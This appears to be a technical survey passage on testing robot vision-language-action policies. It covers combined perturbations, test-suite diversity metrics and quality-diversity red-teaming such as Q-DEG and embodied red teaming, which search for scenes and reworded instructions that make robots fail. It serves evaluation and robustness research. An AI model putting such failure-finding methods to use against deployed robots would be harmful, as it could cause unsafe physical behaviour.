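### Do combinations matter for robots?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether a second change makes a robot's task much harder. Xie and colleagues built *Factor World*, a set of simulated tasks with adjustable factors, and tested policies on all 21 pairs of seven factors. They compared each pair with the harder of its two factors:

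(success with both − success with the harder factor alone) / success with the harder factor alone

For 16 of the 21 pairs, the result was between −6% and +6%. Some pairs, such as new lighting with new distracting objects, were easier than the harder of the two factors alone. The researchers concluded that factors can be studied one at a time.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six changes: object layout, background, lighting, camera, the robot's starting pose and image noise. They ran 2,000 trials for each condition. By the *Factor World* formula, the model did 18% to 51% worse on every pair than on the harder of its two changes alone.

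Their own measure, the *compositionality gap*, uses four success rates. Let s00 be the rate with neither change, s10 and s01 the rates with one change, and s11 the rate with both. Dividing each by the total S = s00 + s10 + s01 + s11 gives the share of successes that comes from each condition, assuming equal numbers of trials. The gap is the share from the condition with both changes, minus the value expected if the two changes were independent among the successes:

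gap = s11/S − [(s10 + s11)/S] × [(s01 + s11)/S]

Putting everything over S² gives

gap = [s11(s00 + s10 + s01 + s11) − (s10 + s11)(s01 + s11)] / S²

Multiplying out the brackets cancels every term except two:

gap = (s11·s00 − s10·s01) / S²

Since S² is positive, the gap has the sign of s11·s00 − s10·s01. The gap is zero when s11 = s10·s01/s00, that is, when each change removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the other change is present. For example, if one change alone leaves 80% of successes and the other alone leaves 50%, the gap is zero if both together leave 40%.

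The gap was negative for all 15 pairs, and the difference from independence was statistically significant at the 5% level for 12 of them. The table shows six of the 15 pairs, with expected rates calculated from the unperturbed success rate of 97.1%.

| Changes | Harder change alone | Expected with a zero gap | Measured | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and lighting | 82.1% | 72.5% | 67.1% | 0.12 |
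| Layout and lighting | 71.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 0.27 |
| Background and noise | 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% | < 0.001 |
| Background and camera | 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% | < 0.001 |
| Starting pose and noise | 39.1% | 28.8% | 22.2% | < 0.001 |
| Camera and starting pose | 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% | 0.009 |

The background is the most striking case. Changing it alone lowered the policy's performance by about 11 percentage points, but changing it together with the camera view lowered performance by almost 20 points more than changing the camera view alone. A tester who varied one factor at a time would have considered the background a minor problem.

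*Factor World* also includes a test on a real robot, which makes a direct comparison possible. The success rate was 0.917 with no change, 0.528 with a new table texture, 0.889 with a new background and 0.556 with both. Therefore

s11·s00 − s10·s01 = 0.556 × 0.917 − 0.528 × 0.889 = 0.510 − 0.469 = +0.041

The gap is positive, unlike the negative gap in *LIBERO-Plus*. The success rate with both changes was 55.6%, but it would have been 51.2% if the gap had been zero.

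This is very weak evidence that the changes offset each other. Xie and colleagues used three new textures and three new backgrounds, with 12 trials for each. The percentages match 19 successes out of 36 for the texture alone and 20 out of 36 for both. Two more failures would have made the gap negative. The standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 trials, compared with about 1 point with 2,000, so the real-robot test could easily have missed an interaction the size of the one Fei and colleagues found.

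The difference in simulation is likely due to the policies and the changes tested. Xie and colleagues trained fairly small networks on deliberately varied scenes and, in their main comparison of factors, moved the camera by no more than 2.5 cm along each axis. Fei and colleagues used a large VLA trained on one benchmark's standard scenes and made much bigger changes, such as placing the camera at up to twice its original distance. They also varied the robot's starting pose, which Xie and colleagues did not. Sample size does not explain the difference, because Xie and colleagues used 100 test environments per factor, three tasks and five training runs per task.

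Training can also change these results. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The pair results therefore apply to one policy with one training history, and a retrained policy may have different weak pairs.

Whether two factors interact also depends on how an interaction is defined. Suppose a policy always succeeds in the normal scene and succeeds 80% of the time under either of two changes alone. If it succeeds 70% of the time under both, its success rate is 12.5% lower in relative terms than under one change, so Xie and colleagues would count the pair as harder. But the compositionality gap would be positive, because the success rate would be only 64% if the two losses were independent.

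Adding the losses in percentage points instead of multiplying the survival rates would mean that eight of the 15 pairs in *LIBERO-Plus* did better than expected. Addition is a poor baseline here because it predicts a success rate below zero for the camera and starting pose together, but the example shows that a negative gap means a pair did worse than expected in proportional terms, not necessarily in percentage points.

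### What average success hides

Both studies average over many combinations, while a tester looking for failures wants to find the particular combinations that cause them. Suppose a policy succeeds in 52.8% of runs with a new table texture. Adding any of 97 new backgrounds doesn't change this rate, but adding any of three others makes the policy fail every time. Its average success rate with both changes is then 51.2%, a relative drop of only 3% from the rate with the texture alone. By the *Factor World* criterion, the pair is no harder than the texture alone, even though the policy always fails with three of the 100 backgrounds.

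A negative gap can mislead in the other direction. A blurred image and a shifted camera might each make the gripper slightly less accurate, so that many grasps fail when both are present, without any special combination of values. A tester would have good reason to combine the two changes, but covering every pair of blur level and camera angle might add little.

Averages also don't show which scenes fail. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers four questions about images. When only the image is damaged, the model gets questions 1 and 2 right, and when only the text is damaged, it gets 1 and 3 right. When both are damaged, it might get 1 and 3 right, or 2 and 3. Its accuracy is 50% either way, but if it gets 2 and 3 right, it fails question 1, the only one it answered correctly under each kind of damage alone. Detecting this requires running the same questions,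 or the same robot scenes, under every condition.

### Reduced suites and a complete library

For each of 1,500 questions, Wan and Wang tested every pairing of 20 damaged images with 20 damaged texts, 400 in all. They used five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text damage, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Because they had all the results, they could choose any smaller suite afterwards and see which failures it would have missed.

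For two Qwen models, Wan and Wang selected the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form and under each of the 40 single changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the tests that combined changes to these questions failed, but 26% to 29% of the questions failed in at least one combination. In one example, mild blur and a few misread characters each left the answer correct, but together they changed it from "black" to "brown". Chance explains little of this, because about 90% of the failed tests failed again when Wan and Wang repeated them, compared with fewer than 1% of matched tests that had first passed.

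They then compared ways to choose 25 of the 400 combinations. The table shows how many of the vulnerable questions each method found.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than the same number of random tests, which supports spreading tests over pairs of factor values. But starting with the strongest damage beat even the best of the 64 arrays. Using past failures to choose tests did better still, though it requires first collecting results from other models. Testing only the strongest damage would also miss some failures, since 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed in at least one other combination.

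What counts as full coverage also depends heavily on the choice of factors. Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of image damage and the kind and strength of text damage as four factors, so 25 tests covered every pair of values. If they had treated the damaged image and the damaged text as two factors with 20 values each, covering every pair would have taken 400 tests.

These results concern visual question answering, in which a model gives a single answer. A robot keeps receiving new images, so it may recover from a small error, or the error may grow as the robot moves. A complete library for a robot would settle this more directly, but at the *VLATest* average of about 20 seconds per task, running 1,500 scenes under 441 conditions would take roughly 3,700 hours of computing for each policy, even with one run per condition.

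## Diversity of task descriptions and images

T-way coverage works only if someone can describe every scene with a fixed list of factors. A language model that invents household tasks may return "water the plant", "close the laptop" and "sort the buttons", which share few factors. Researchers who study suites of such tasks usually measure how much the task descriptions, or the camera images at the start of each task, differ from one another. This requires neither a list of factors nor any rollouts.

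All 1,024 situations in the mug example could share the instruction "pick up the mug", so a text measure would give a suite zero diversity even if it contained all three failure modes. The images would differ, but an image measure would miss changes to the instruction, which can also make a policy fail.

### Word overlap

*Self-BLEU* measures how much the descriptions in a suite repeat one another's wording. It builds on BLEU, a score for comparing a machine translation with human reference translations. For n from 1 to 4, let p_n be the share of a text's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference, where a repeated sequence counts no more often than it appears in any one reference. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty B that falls below 1 if the text is shorter than its references:

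BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Self-BLEU uses each description in turn as the text and all the others as its references, then takes the average:

Self-BLEU = (1/N) × [sum over i of BLEU(description i, all other descriptions)]

Lower values mean more varied wording, and some papers report 1 − Self-BLEU so that higher is better.

Task descriptions can be worded similarly but describe different tasks, or be worded differently but describe the same task. "Put the mug on the plate" and "put the plate on the mug" describe opposite results, but they share all six words and four of their five two-word sequences. Their BLEU score for sequences of up to two words is therefore √(1 × 0.8) = 0.89. "Pick up the mug" and "lift that cup" can describe the same task, but their score is 0 because they share no words.

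Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the size of the suite, because each new description is another reference that the others can match. *ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2025) therefore drew samples of equal size from each suite it compared, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. It did not use Self-BLEU for its manipulation tasks because the descriptions were too short.

### Embedding distance

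Embeddings can recognise that "mug" and "cup" are related. If every embedding e_i has length 1, the cosine similarity of two descriptions is the dot product e_i·e_j, and the usual diversity score is the mean pairwise cosine distance:

mean distance = 1 − [sum over all i ≠ j of e_i·e_j] / [N(N − 1)]

The squared length of the sum of all the embeddings is N plus the same sum of dot products. Substituting this gives

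mean distance = 1 − (|e_1 + … + e_N|² − N) / [N(N − 1)]

For a given number of tests, the score therefore depends only on the length of that total vector, so two suites can get the same score even if their tests are arranged very differently.

Chen and colleagues use a logarithmic version. They average each task's similarity to all the others, take the logarithm, average over tasks and reverse the sign:

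diversity = −(1/N) × [sum over i of log( (1/(N − 1)) × [sum over j ≠ i of e_i·e_j] )]

A score of 0.75 corresponds to a typical similarity of e^(−0.75), or about 0.47, and a score of 1.28 to about 0.28. The logarithm gives outliers a lot of influence. In a set of ten tasks, one task with an average similarity of 0.001 to the rest adds 0.69 to the score. If a task's average similarity is zero or negative, the score is undefined.

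### Clusters and spread

Neither of these averages can reliably tell a few tight clusters from an even spread. In an invented example, two suites have four tests each. The first has two near-copies of a mug task and two near-copies of a drawer task, with a similarity of 0.98 within each pair and 0.01 between tests from different pairs. The second has four different tasks, and any two of them have a similarity of 1/3. The mean pairwise similarity is 1/3 in both suites.

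| Measure | Two tight pairs | Four spread-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine distance | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Log-similarity score | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average distance to the nearest other test | 0.02 | 0.667 |
| Geometric diversity | 0.0016 | 0.593 |
| Vendi score | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The suites tie on the first two measures and differ on the other three. The distance to the nearest other test is the simplest, but it would also be tiny for a suite of 500 different tasks that each appeared twice.

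*Geometric diversity* treats the embeddings as the edges of a box and measures its squared volume. If V is a matrix with one embedding per row, the formula is

geometric diversity = det(V Vᵀ)

For two embeddings of length 1, the determinant equals 1 minus the square of their cosine similarity. Near-copies bring it close to zero, and an exact duplicate makes it zero. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) therefore remove duplicates before computing the score. They also take its logarithm, because the determinant of a large matrix can be too big for a computer to represent.

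The volume is also zero if a suite has more tests than the embedding has dimensions. MiniLM, a common text encoder, produces 384 numbers per description, so any suite of more than 384 tasks would score zero. Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoid this by using a layer of their image network that has enough features.

The *Vendi score* estimates how many distinct tests a suite is worth. Let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of tests, with 1 on the diagonal, and let λ_1 to λ_N be the eigenvalues of K/N. They add up to 1, so the score can treat them like probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy:

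Vendi score = exp(−[sum over i of λ_i × log λ_i])

The Vendi score is 1 if all tests are identical and N if no two are similar at all. For the two tight pairs, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005, so the suite is as diverse as about two completely different tests. For the spread-out suite, they are 0.5, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives a score of about 3.5. Of the five measures, the Vendi score is probably the easiest to interpret for a large suite, but like the others, it is only as reliable as the similarities it is computed from.

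### Scores for generated tasks

*RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the most detailed comparisons. Its system uses GPT-4 to propose a task for a given object, choose the size and position of the other objects, and write the objective for training a robot. The paper compares 106 of the system's tasks with four hand-made task sets and with GenSim, another generator based on a language model. Lower values in the table mean more diversity.

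| Task set | Tasks | Self-BLEU | Text similarity (Sentence-BERT) | Image similarity (ViT) | Image similarity (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGen | 106 | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.193 | 0.762 |
| Behavior-100 | 100 | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.389 | 0.833 |
| RLBench | 106 | 0.317 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.864 |
| MetaWorld | 50 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.517 | 0.867 |
| ManiSkill2 | 20 | 0.674 | 0.194 | 0.332 | 0.828 |
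| GenSim | 70 | 0.378 | 0.288 | 0.717 | 0.932 |

The two image columns measure the same scenes with different encoders. ViT was trained to classify objects in photographs, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions. RoboGen's scenes have an average similarity of 0.193 under ViT and 0.762 under CLIP. If every pair of scenes had exactly the average similarity, the Vendi score would be about 68 under ViT and about 5 under CLIP. A diversity figure therefore means little unless the encoder is named.

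The rankings are much more stable here. The two image encoders disagree only about the order of RLBench and Behavior-100. The exception among the text measures is ManiSkill2, which ranks second for embedding diversity but last for Self-BLEU, even though its small size should have helped it. Its descriptions may follow a fixed pattern with different objects filled in.

In *ReGen*, Nguyen and colleagues later compared several of the same task sets, also with Sentence-BERT, but obtained different values. The values in RoboGen's own table, converted to distances, are 0.835 for RoboGen and 0.800 for RLBench. *ReGen* reports 0.579 for RoboGen and 0.582 for RLBench, so RoboGen no longer scores higher. The *ReGen* comparison included only 46 manipulation tasks from RoboGen, which may explain part of the difference. Different versions of the encoder or the descriptions may explain the rest.

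Their own generator starts with a behaviour, such as a robot opening a door. A language model proposes reasons for the behaviour, such as letting a pet in or collecting a delivery, and the system places suitable objects in the scene. It produced 38 working environments from 10 RoboGen reward functions, which define what the robot has to achieve. The environments' text diversity was 0.656, compared with 0.554 for the original 10 tasks.

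These are probably not 38 different tests, because the robot still has only 10 different things to do and the simulator leaves out anything it cannot model, such as the pet walking in. The extra objects may distract a policy or obstruct the robot, but the score would rise even if they did neither.

The driving results in *ReGen* show that wording diversity can change greatly with the randomness of a language model's output. When a language model wrote driving scenarios with randomness turned off, wording diversity (1 − Self-BLEU) was 0.41. Turning randomness up raised it to 0.78, higher than ReGen's own 0.74. Embedding diversity rose only from 0.15 to 0.18, while ReGen reached 0.23.

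The same paper gives some evidence on whether more diverse scenarios cause more failures. Nguyen and colleagues compared ReGen with ChatScene, an earlier generator, using the same adversarial driving behaviours for both. ReGen's scenarios had more diverse descriptions for every behaviour. They also caused more collisions when a car met an obstacle while turning (83% against 70%), but the two generators' collision rates were within two percentage points of each other in the other three kinds of traffic situation.

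### New wording for the same task

Word overlap and embedding distance disagreed most clearly as measures of diversity in a study of task instructions. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) showed a vision-language model a picture of the robot's surroundings and asked it for challenging ways to phrase a task. They ran the robot on these instructions, added the ones it failed to the prompt as examples, and repeated this up to three times. At each step the model wrote five sets of instructions, and the researchers gave the robot the most diverse set, as measured with CLIP.

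These instructions were clearly more varied in wording, as measured with BLEU, than the original benchmark's instructions or simple paraphrases. Diversity under CLIP and BERT embeddings was about the same, which Karnik and colleagues expected because all the instructions in a set describe the same task and so have similar meanings.

The robot's performance still fell sharply. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, the policy 3D Diffuser Actor succeeded about 90% of the time with the original instructions and 53% with the new ones. On RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a can in a different simulator fell from 76% to 31%. When the instruction was "Find the light source and suppress its glow", the robot succeeded in only 9% of runs.

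In this case, the cruder word count reflected a change that mattered, but the embedding score did not. A good text encoder gives two phrasings of one request nearly the same embedding, even if a policy can follow only one of them. 3D Diffuser Actor encodes its instructions with CLIP, so even small differences between CLIP embeddings can change what a policy does.

The study does not show that varied wording caused the failures. The new instructions also contained rarer words, more steps and unnecessary details, and the search selected for failure as well as diversity. Some of the instructions may not have described the task correctly. One of the worst instructions for pushing an object into a drawer, "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", never mentions the object, so a robot that obeyed it would fail the benchmark's check.

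Karnik and colleagues describe their formula for choosing the most diverse set as an average cosine distance, but the printed version adds up cosine similarities, so maximising it would select the most repetitive set. This may be only a misprint, since the paper's final comparison uses 1 minus the similarity. But if the code followed the printed formula, that would be another reason the CLIP score did not rise.

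### Three generators and four text encoders

Chen and colleagues made the most direct test of how much the text encoder matters. They compared three generators by computing the log-similarity score, where higher means more diverse, with four encoders. GenSim produces tabletop tasks such as stacking blocks, RoboGen covers a wider range of household objects, and BBSEA proposes tasks for a given scene and has ChatGPT choose from a list of ready-made robot actions. Of the encoders, MiniLM and MPNet are small networks trained to compare sentences, while the two Llama models are large language models built to generate text.

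| Generator | MiniLM | MPNet | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| RoboGen | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| BBSEA | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

GenSim is the least diverse generator under MiniLM and the most diverse under Llama-3.2-90B. Chen and colleagues suggest that the encoders emphasize different parts of a description because of how they were trained, and conclude that text measures do not reliably capture the diversity of generated tasks. They also attribute some of RoboGen's results to vague descriptions, which can make different tasks look alike.

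They therefore added a measure based on recorded robot movements. They trained a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the robot's action. If the tasks in a group all involve similar motion, the model should predict it well after training on only a few runs. If the motion is varied, the prediction error should start high and fall as the model trains on more data.

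For most tasks they collected 40 runs, trained the model on 10, 20 or all 40, and measured its error on all 40. The next table gives the results for GenSim's four groups of tasks, along with two of the text scores.

| GenSim group | MiniLM | Llama-3.2-90B | Error after 10 runs | Error after 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | 0.55 | 0.15 | 245.0 | 29.5 |
| Stacking | 0.49 | 0.33 | 115.0 | 24.5 |
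| Assembling | 0.53 | 0.29 | 105.4 | 29.6 |
| Piles | 0.42 | 0.40 | 68.3 | 14.5 |

The errors make sense because every task in the "piles" group consists of pushing small objects to a target area, while the "placement" tasks involve different objects and different ways of putting them down.

The two text encoders rank the groups in exactly opposite orders. The rank correlation with the error after 10 runs is +0.8 for MiniLM and −0.8 for Llama-3.2-90B. Chen and colleagues do not report these correlations, which are calculated from the table and rest on only four points. A random ordering of four groups would reach +0.8 or higher one time in six, so this result only weakly suggests that MiniLM is the better choice.

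BBSEA's tasks provide a clearer check. Chen and colleagues noticed that many of its 26 drawer tasks have nearly the same description, such as opening the drawer by its handle. As expected, MiniLM rates the drawer tasks as less diverse than the 49 tabletop tasks, with scores of 0.37 and 1.22. Both Llama models rate the drawer tasks as slightly more diverse. The world model's results agree with MiniLM's, with an error after 10 runs of 402 for the drawer tasks and 562 for the tabletop tasks.

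World-model error also has weaknesses. RoboGen's two groups had errors of only 16 and 46 after 10 runs, mainly because all the runs of a task started from the same state, so these low errors reflect how the data was collected more than the tasks themselves. The recordings also came from different controllers, and BBSEA's included failed attempts, so comparisons between generators are less reliable than comparisons within one. Motion that is hard to predict, such as a ball bouncing off a shelf, can raise the error without adding a new kind of task.

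High scores did not lead to more capable robots either. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on each group of tasks and tested it on variations of the same tasks. BBSEA had the highest world-model errors and the highest text diversity under three of the four encoders, but the policies trained on its tasks never succeeded, and neither did those trained on RoboGen's. Policies trained on GenSim's groups reached average rewards of 0.08 to 0.32, where 1 means success.

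### Choosing an encoder

Later papers have worked around the problem more than solved it. Nguyen and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, which belongs to the same family of sentence encoders as MiniLM and MPNet. This choice is a sensible default given the drawer example, but it does not show whether another encoder would have changed the ranking.

*RoboGene* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a separate system despite its name, reports embedding similarity alongside several measures of word overlap. However, it argues for diversity mainly by counting how many items from fixed lists of 1,137 objects and 118 skills appear in the tasks, which is a form of coverage and needs no encoder. Its generator does use a text encoder to decide which objects suit a kitchen or a laboratory, with a similarity threshold set using human-labelled pairs of objects and scenes.

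Before relying on an encoder for diversity scores, a tester could try it on suites whose relative diversity is known, such as one of near-copies and one of plainly different tasks, and reject it if it ranks them wrongly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did something similar for image classifiers. They studied how well each diversity measure reflected the actual variety of a set of images before examining how it related to faults. Geometric diversity was the measure most closely related to faults.

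Known cases also help readers interpret the score. A CLIP similarity of 0.762 is hard to judge alone, but if the same encoder gives 0.98 for near-copies and 0.70 for unrelated scenes, readers can see that 0.762 is closer to the score for unrelated scenes.

### Impossible tasks

A task that no robot could perform is often unlike anything else in the suite, so it raises the diversity score. Suppose ten feasible tests are all 0.3 apart, and the tester replaces one of them with an impossible test that is 0.9 from the rest. Of the 45 pairs, 36 stay at 0.3 and nine rise to 0.9. The mean distance rises from 0.30 to 0.42, although the suite has lost a useful test.

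Zhang and colleagues collected 900 tasks from each of five sources and had people attempt every task five times by steering a real robot. Feasibility in the table is the average success rate of these attempts. BLEU-4 and cosine similarity are on a scale from 0 to 100, and lower values mean more diversity.

| Source of tasks | BLEU-4 | Cosine similarity | Share of listed skills used | Feasibility |
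|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGene | 1.8 | 29.1 | 91.5% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 34.6 | 25.4% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 34.6 | 24.6% | 67.9% |
| Human experts | 55.6 | 68.9 | 17.7% | 94.8% |
| Fixed rules | 56.5 | 69.8 | 48.4% | 48.1% |

GPT-4o and Gemini wrote far more varied tasks than the human experts according to the text measures, but many of those tasks did not work. Gemini mentioned 515 different objects and GPT-4o 415, but only 247 of Gemini's were on the laboratory's list, compared with 353 of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o therefore mentioned a wider range of objects than Gemini, excluding invented ones.

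The fixed-rule method mechanically combines scenes, objects and skills, and produces nonsense such as cooking a wrench. It used almost twice as many of the listed skills as GPT-4o, but its text scores are the worst in the table, probably because its sentences all follow the same pattern. Text similarity may also understate the variety of the human tasks if the experts wrote in a uniform style.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on 300 tasks from each source except the fixed rules, after removing tasks that could not be set up. The tasks from GPT-4o and Gemini had more varied text, but policies trained on them succeeded 15.8% and 17.8% of the time in tests with new objects, lighting and wording, slightly less than the 19.0% for the human tasks. The policy trained on RoboGene's tasks reached 40.2%, but those tasks also covered many more skills, so the result can't be attributed to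 their low text similarity. A suite that is of little use for training could also still expose a robot's failures in testing.

Broken scenes cause the same problem for image scores. In *RoboGen*, Wang and colleagues checked 155 generated tasks by hand and found 13 with faulty scenes, including a printer without a movable paper tray. Chen and colleagues found that RoboGen's objects often collide when they load, which leaves the scene cluttered and hard to recognise. GenSim's scenes matched their tasks best. In RoboGen's own comparison, its images are the most diverse and GenSim's the least, but unintended clutter may explain some of that gap.

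Testers can avoid most of this problem by removing infeasible tasks before computing diversity, so that the score covers only tests that could reveal something about the policy.

### Large changes in appearance and small changes in position

Even among feasible tests, a large distance between two images doesn't always mean that the robot faces a different problem. New wallpaper behind the table changes much of the image and can change its embedding substantially, even if the arm's path stays the same. A suite of 100 mug scenes with 100 different wallpapers could easily get a higher image diversity score than a suite with 100 different mug positions.

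Purely visual changes to a scene, such as new wallpaper, may still matter to the policy. In the real-robot test from *Factor World*, a new table texture did far more harm than a new background, although both changes were purely visual. An image encoder can assign a distance to each change, but that distance doesn't take into account which changes confuse the policy under test.

Small changes in position cause the reverse problem. If a drawer handle moves by 2 cm and the gripper tolerates an error of 1 cm, the robot has to move differently or it will miss. The task description is still "open the drawer", so the text distance is zero. In an image 224 pixels wide that shows one metre of the scene, the handle moves by about 4.5 pixels, and an encoder trained to recognise objects will probably give the two images nearly identical embeddings.

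## Diversity as the policy under test sees it

The distance that an image or text encoder gives between two situations doesn't depend on the policy under test. Neither does the Euclidean distance between scene parameters, which the search by Kanwal and colleagues uses. Another approach is to count two situations as different only if the policy responds to them differently. A hundred wallpapers that don't change the policy's response then add almost nothing to a suite's diversity, but moving a drawer handle by 2 cm adds something if the gripper goes to a different place.

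The policy's response can be the actions it chooses, the activity inside its network or the states its actions lead to. Many policies choose actions partly at random, so two runs of the same scene differ a little. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, a study of robots that move without a proper instruction. They compared the first few actions a policy planned with and without an instruction, using the same image and random seed. They treated the two plans as different only if the distance between them exceeded a threshold set from the policy's own random variation. A diversity measure could use the same kind of threshold.

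### Neuron coverage

The first well-known measure of this kind came from Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*. For most of the neural networks they tested, a single random input executed all of the program's code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed *neuron coverage*:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons)

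In one example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. If a second picture activated two of the remaining three, coverage would rise to 87.5%. Later versions of the measure count groups of neurons instead of single ones. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that such measures reflect simple diversity in tests of language models but do little to reveal errors.

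Neuron coverage resembles one-way coverage of factors because it counts each activated neuron once, regardless of which others are active. Pei and colleagues describe a network that might mistake a clown's face for a car because the face activates its neurons for "nose" and "red" together. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would cover both neurons without activating them together. A policy embedding avoids this problem because it records the activity of a whole layer at once, so a new combination of active neurons gives a new vector.

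### Quality-diversity archives

An archive divides a space of chosen features, called *measures*, into cells and keeps the best test found for each cell. Nikolaidis gives the example of a robot that must move a pot to a stove while working with a person. One measure is how rationally the person behaves, and the other is the distance between the pot and the stove. A test scores higher the worse the task goes. This kind of search is called *quality diversity* because it looks for high-scoring tests in many cells.

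The MAP-Elites algorithm starts with some random scenarios. It then repeatedly picks a stored scenario at random, changes its parameters slightly and runs the result. The new scenario enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there. Purely random sampling tends to fill the archive poorly. For example, if one measure is the average distance between many objects, almost all random scenes fall near the middle of the range.

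When testers search for failures, the archive's score is

archive score = sum over all filled cells of the highest failure rate found in that cell

A hundred scenes in one cell, each with a failure rate of 75%, score 0.75, while ten scenes in ten different cells, each with a failure rate of 50%, score 5. But 20 cells with a failure rate of 25% also score 5, so a report should give the number of filled cells alongside the total score.

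### How Q-DEG works

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-picked measures with the policy's internal activity. Its method, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction fixed and searches for scenes in which a VLA often fails.

Each scene has 25 parameters. Fifteen set the camera pose, the position of the light, the background colour and the colour of reflections, and the other ten set the positions of objects. If a new scene no longer matches its instruction, for example because "the bowl next to the plate" is now far from the plate, an optimiser moves the objects by the smallest amount that makes the scene match again.

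The policy attempts the task four times in each scene. The scene's score f is the share of attempts that fail, except that f is 0 when all four fail. The possible scores are therefore 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

At the start of each rollout, Q-DEG also records the activations in the last layer before the network produces an action. The average over the four rollouts is the scene's policy embedding, a vector of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on the policy. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, reduces this vector to two numbers. Zhao and colleagues fitted the two directions to 32 random scenes per task. In a larger sample, two such directions accounted for about half of the variance. The two numbers determine the scene's cell in a 100 × 100 grid.

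An algorithm called CMA-ES proposes new scenes in batches of eight. It draws them from a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 parameters and shifts the distribution towards the scenes that earn the highest rewards. Rewarding only improvements on a cell's best score would give the search little guidance, because f has so few possible values. Q-DEG instead gives each cell a threshold t, which starts at 0 and rises slowly:

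reward = f − t

new t = 0.9 × t + 0.1 × max(f, t)

The first scene in a cell with a score of 0.75 earns a reward of 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075. A second scene with the same score earns 0.675, and a fifth earns 0.49, slightly less than a scene with a score of 0.5 would earn in an empty cell. This increasingly steers the search away from cells where it has already found many failures. Q-DEG also subtracts a penalty for repairs. When no new scene earns a positive reward, the search restarts from a scene in the archive.

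### Comparison with simpler searches

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two simpler methods. One drew random scenes close to the standard ones, and the other used CMA-ES to maximise the failure rate alone. Each method was allowed 3,200 rollouts. They tested OpenVLA-OFT and two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence, π0-FAST and π0.5, on tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks.

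Q-DEG's scenes had the highest average image distance for all three policies, measured with the DINOv2 encoder. For the two weaker policies, pure failure search found about as many usable scenes (those with at least one success and one failure) as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. For π0.5, whose failures were harder to find, Q-DEG found more usable scenes. Image distance is a useful check because Q-DEG does not optimise it directly, but it does not show that the policy failed in different ways.

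The researchers then fine-tuned each policy on its own successful rollouts from each method's scenes. They tested the fine-tuned policies on the standard tasks and on held-out scenes from each method. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Policy | Test scenes | Before fine-tuning | Tuned on random scenes | Tuned on failure search | Tuned on Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Standard | 96.8 | 68.6 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
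| | Random | 29.2 | 39.4 | 37.8 | 48.7 |
| | Failure search | 27.9 | 38.5 | 24.8 | 29.8 |
| | Q-DEG | 54.8 | 51.3 | 36.9 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Standard | 96.2 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| | Random | 56.3 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| | Failure search | 45.8 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 75.8 |
| | Q-DEG | 47.2 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Standard | 98.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| | Random | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
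| | Failure search | 55.0 | 49.4 | 69.2 | 58.0 |
| | Q-DEG | 38.0 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 81.8 |

Fine-tuning with Q-DEG raised success on all nine sets of difficult scenes and gave the best result on six of them. By contrast, fine-tuning π0-FAST on the scenes from pure failure search made it worse even on other scenes from the same search. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the less varied scenes led the policies to adapt to a narrow range of failures.

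This is good evidence for seeking varied failures, but it does not show that policy embeddings are the best way to find them. Neither of the simpler methods used an archive, so an archive based on image embeddings or object positions might have done just as well. For π0.5, Q-DEG also supplied more scenes to train on, which could explain part of its advantage.

### Scenes that always fail

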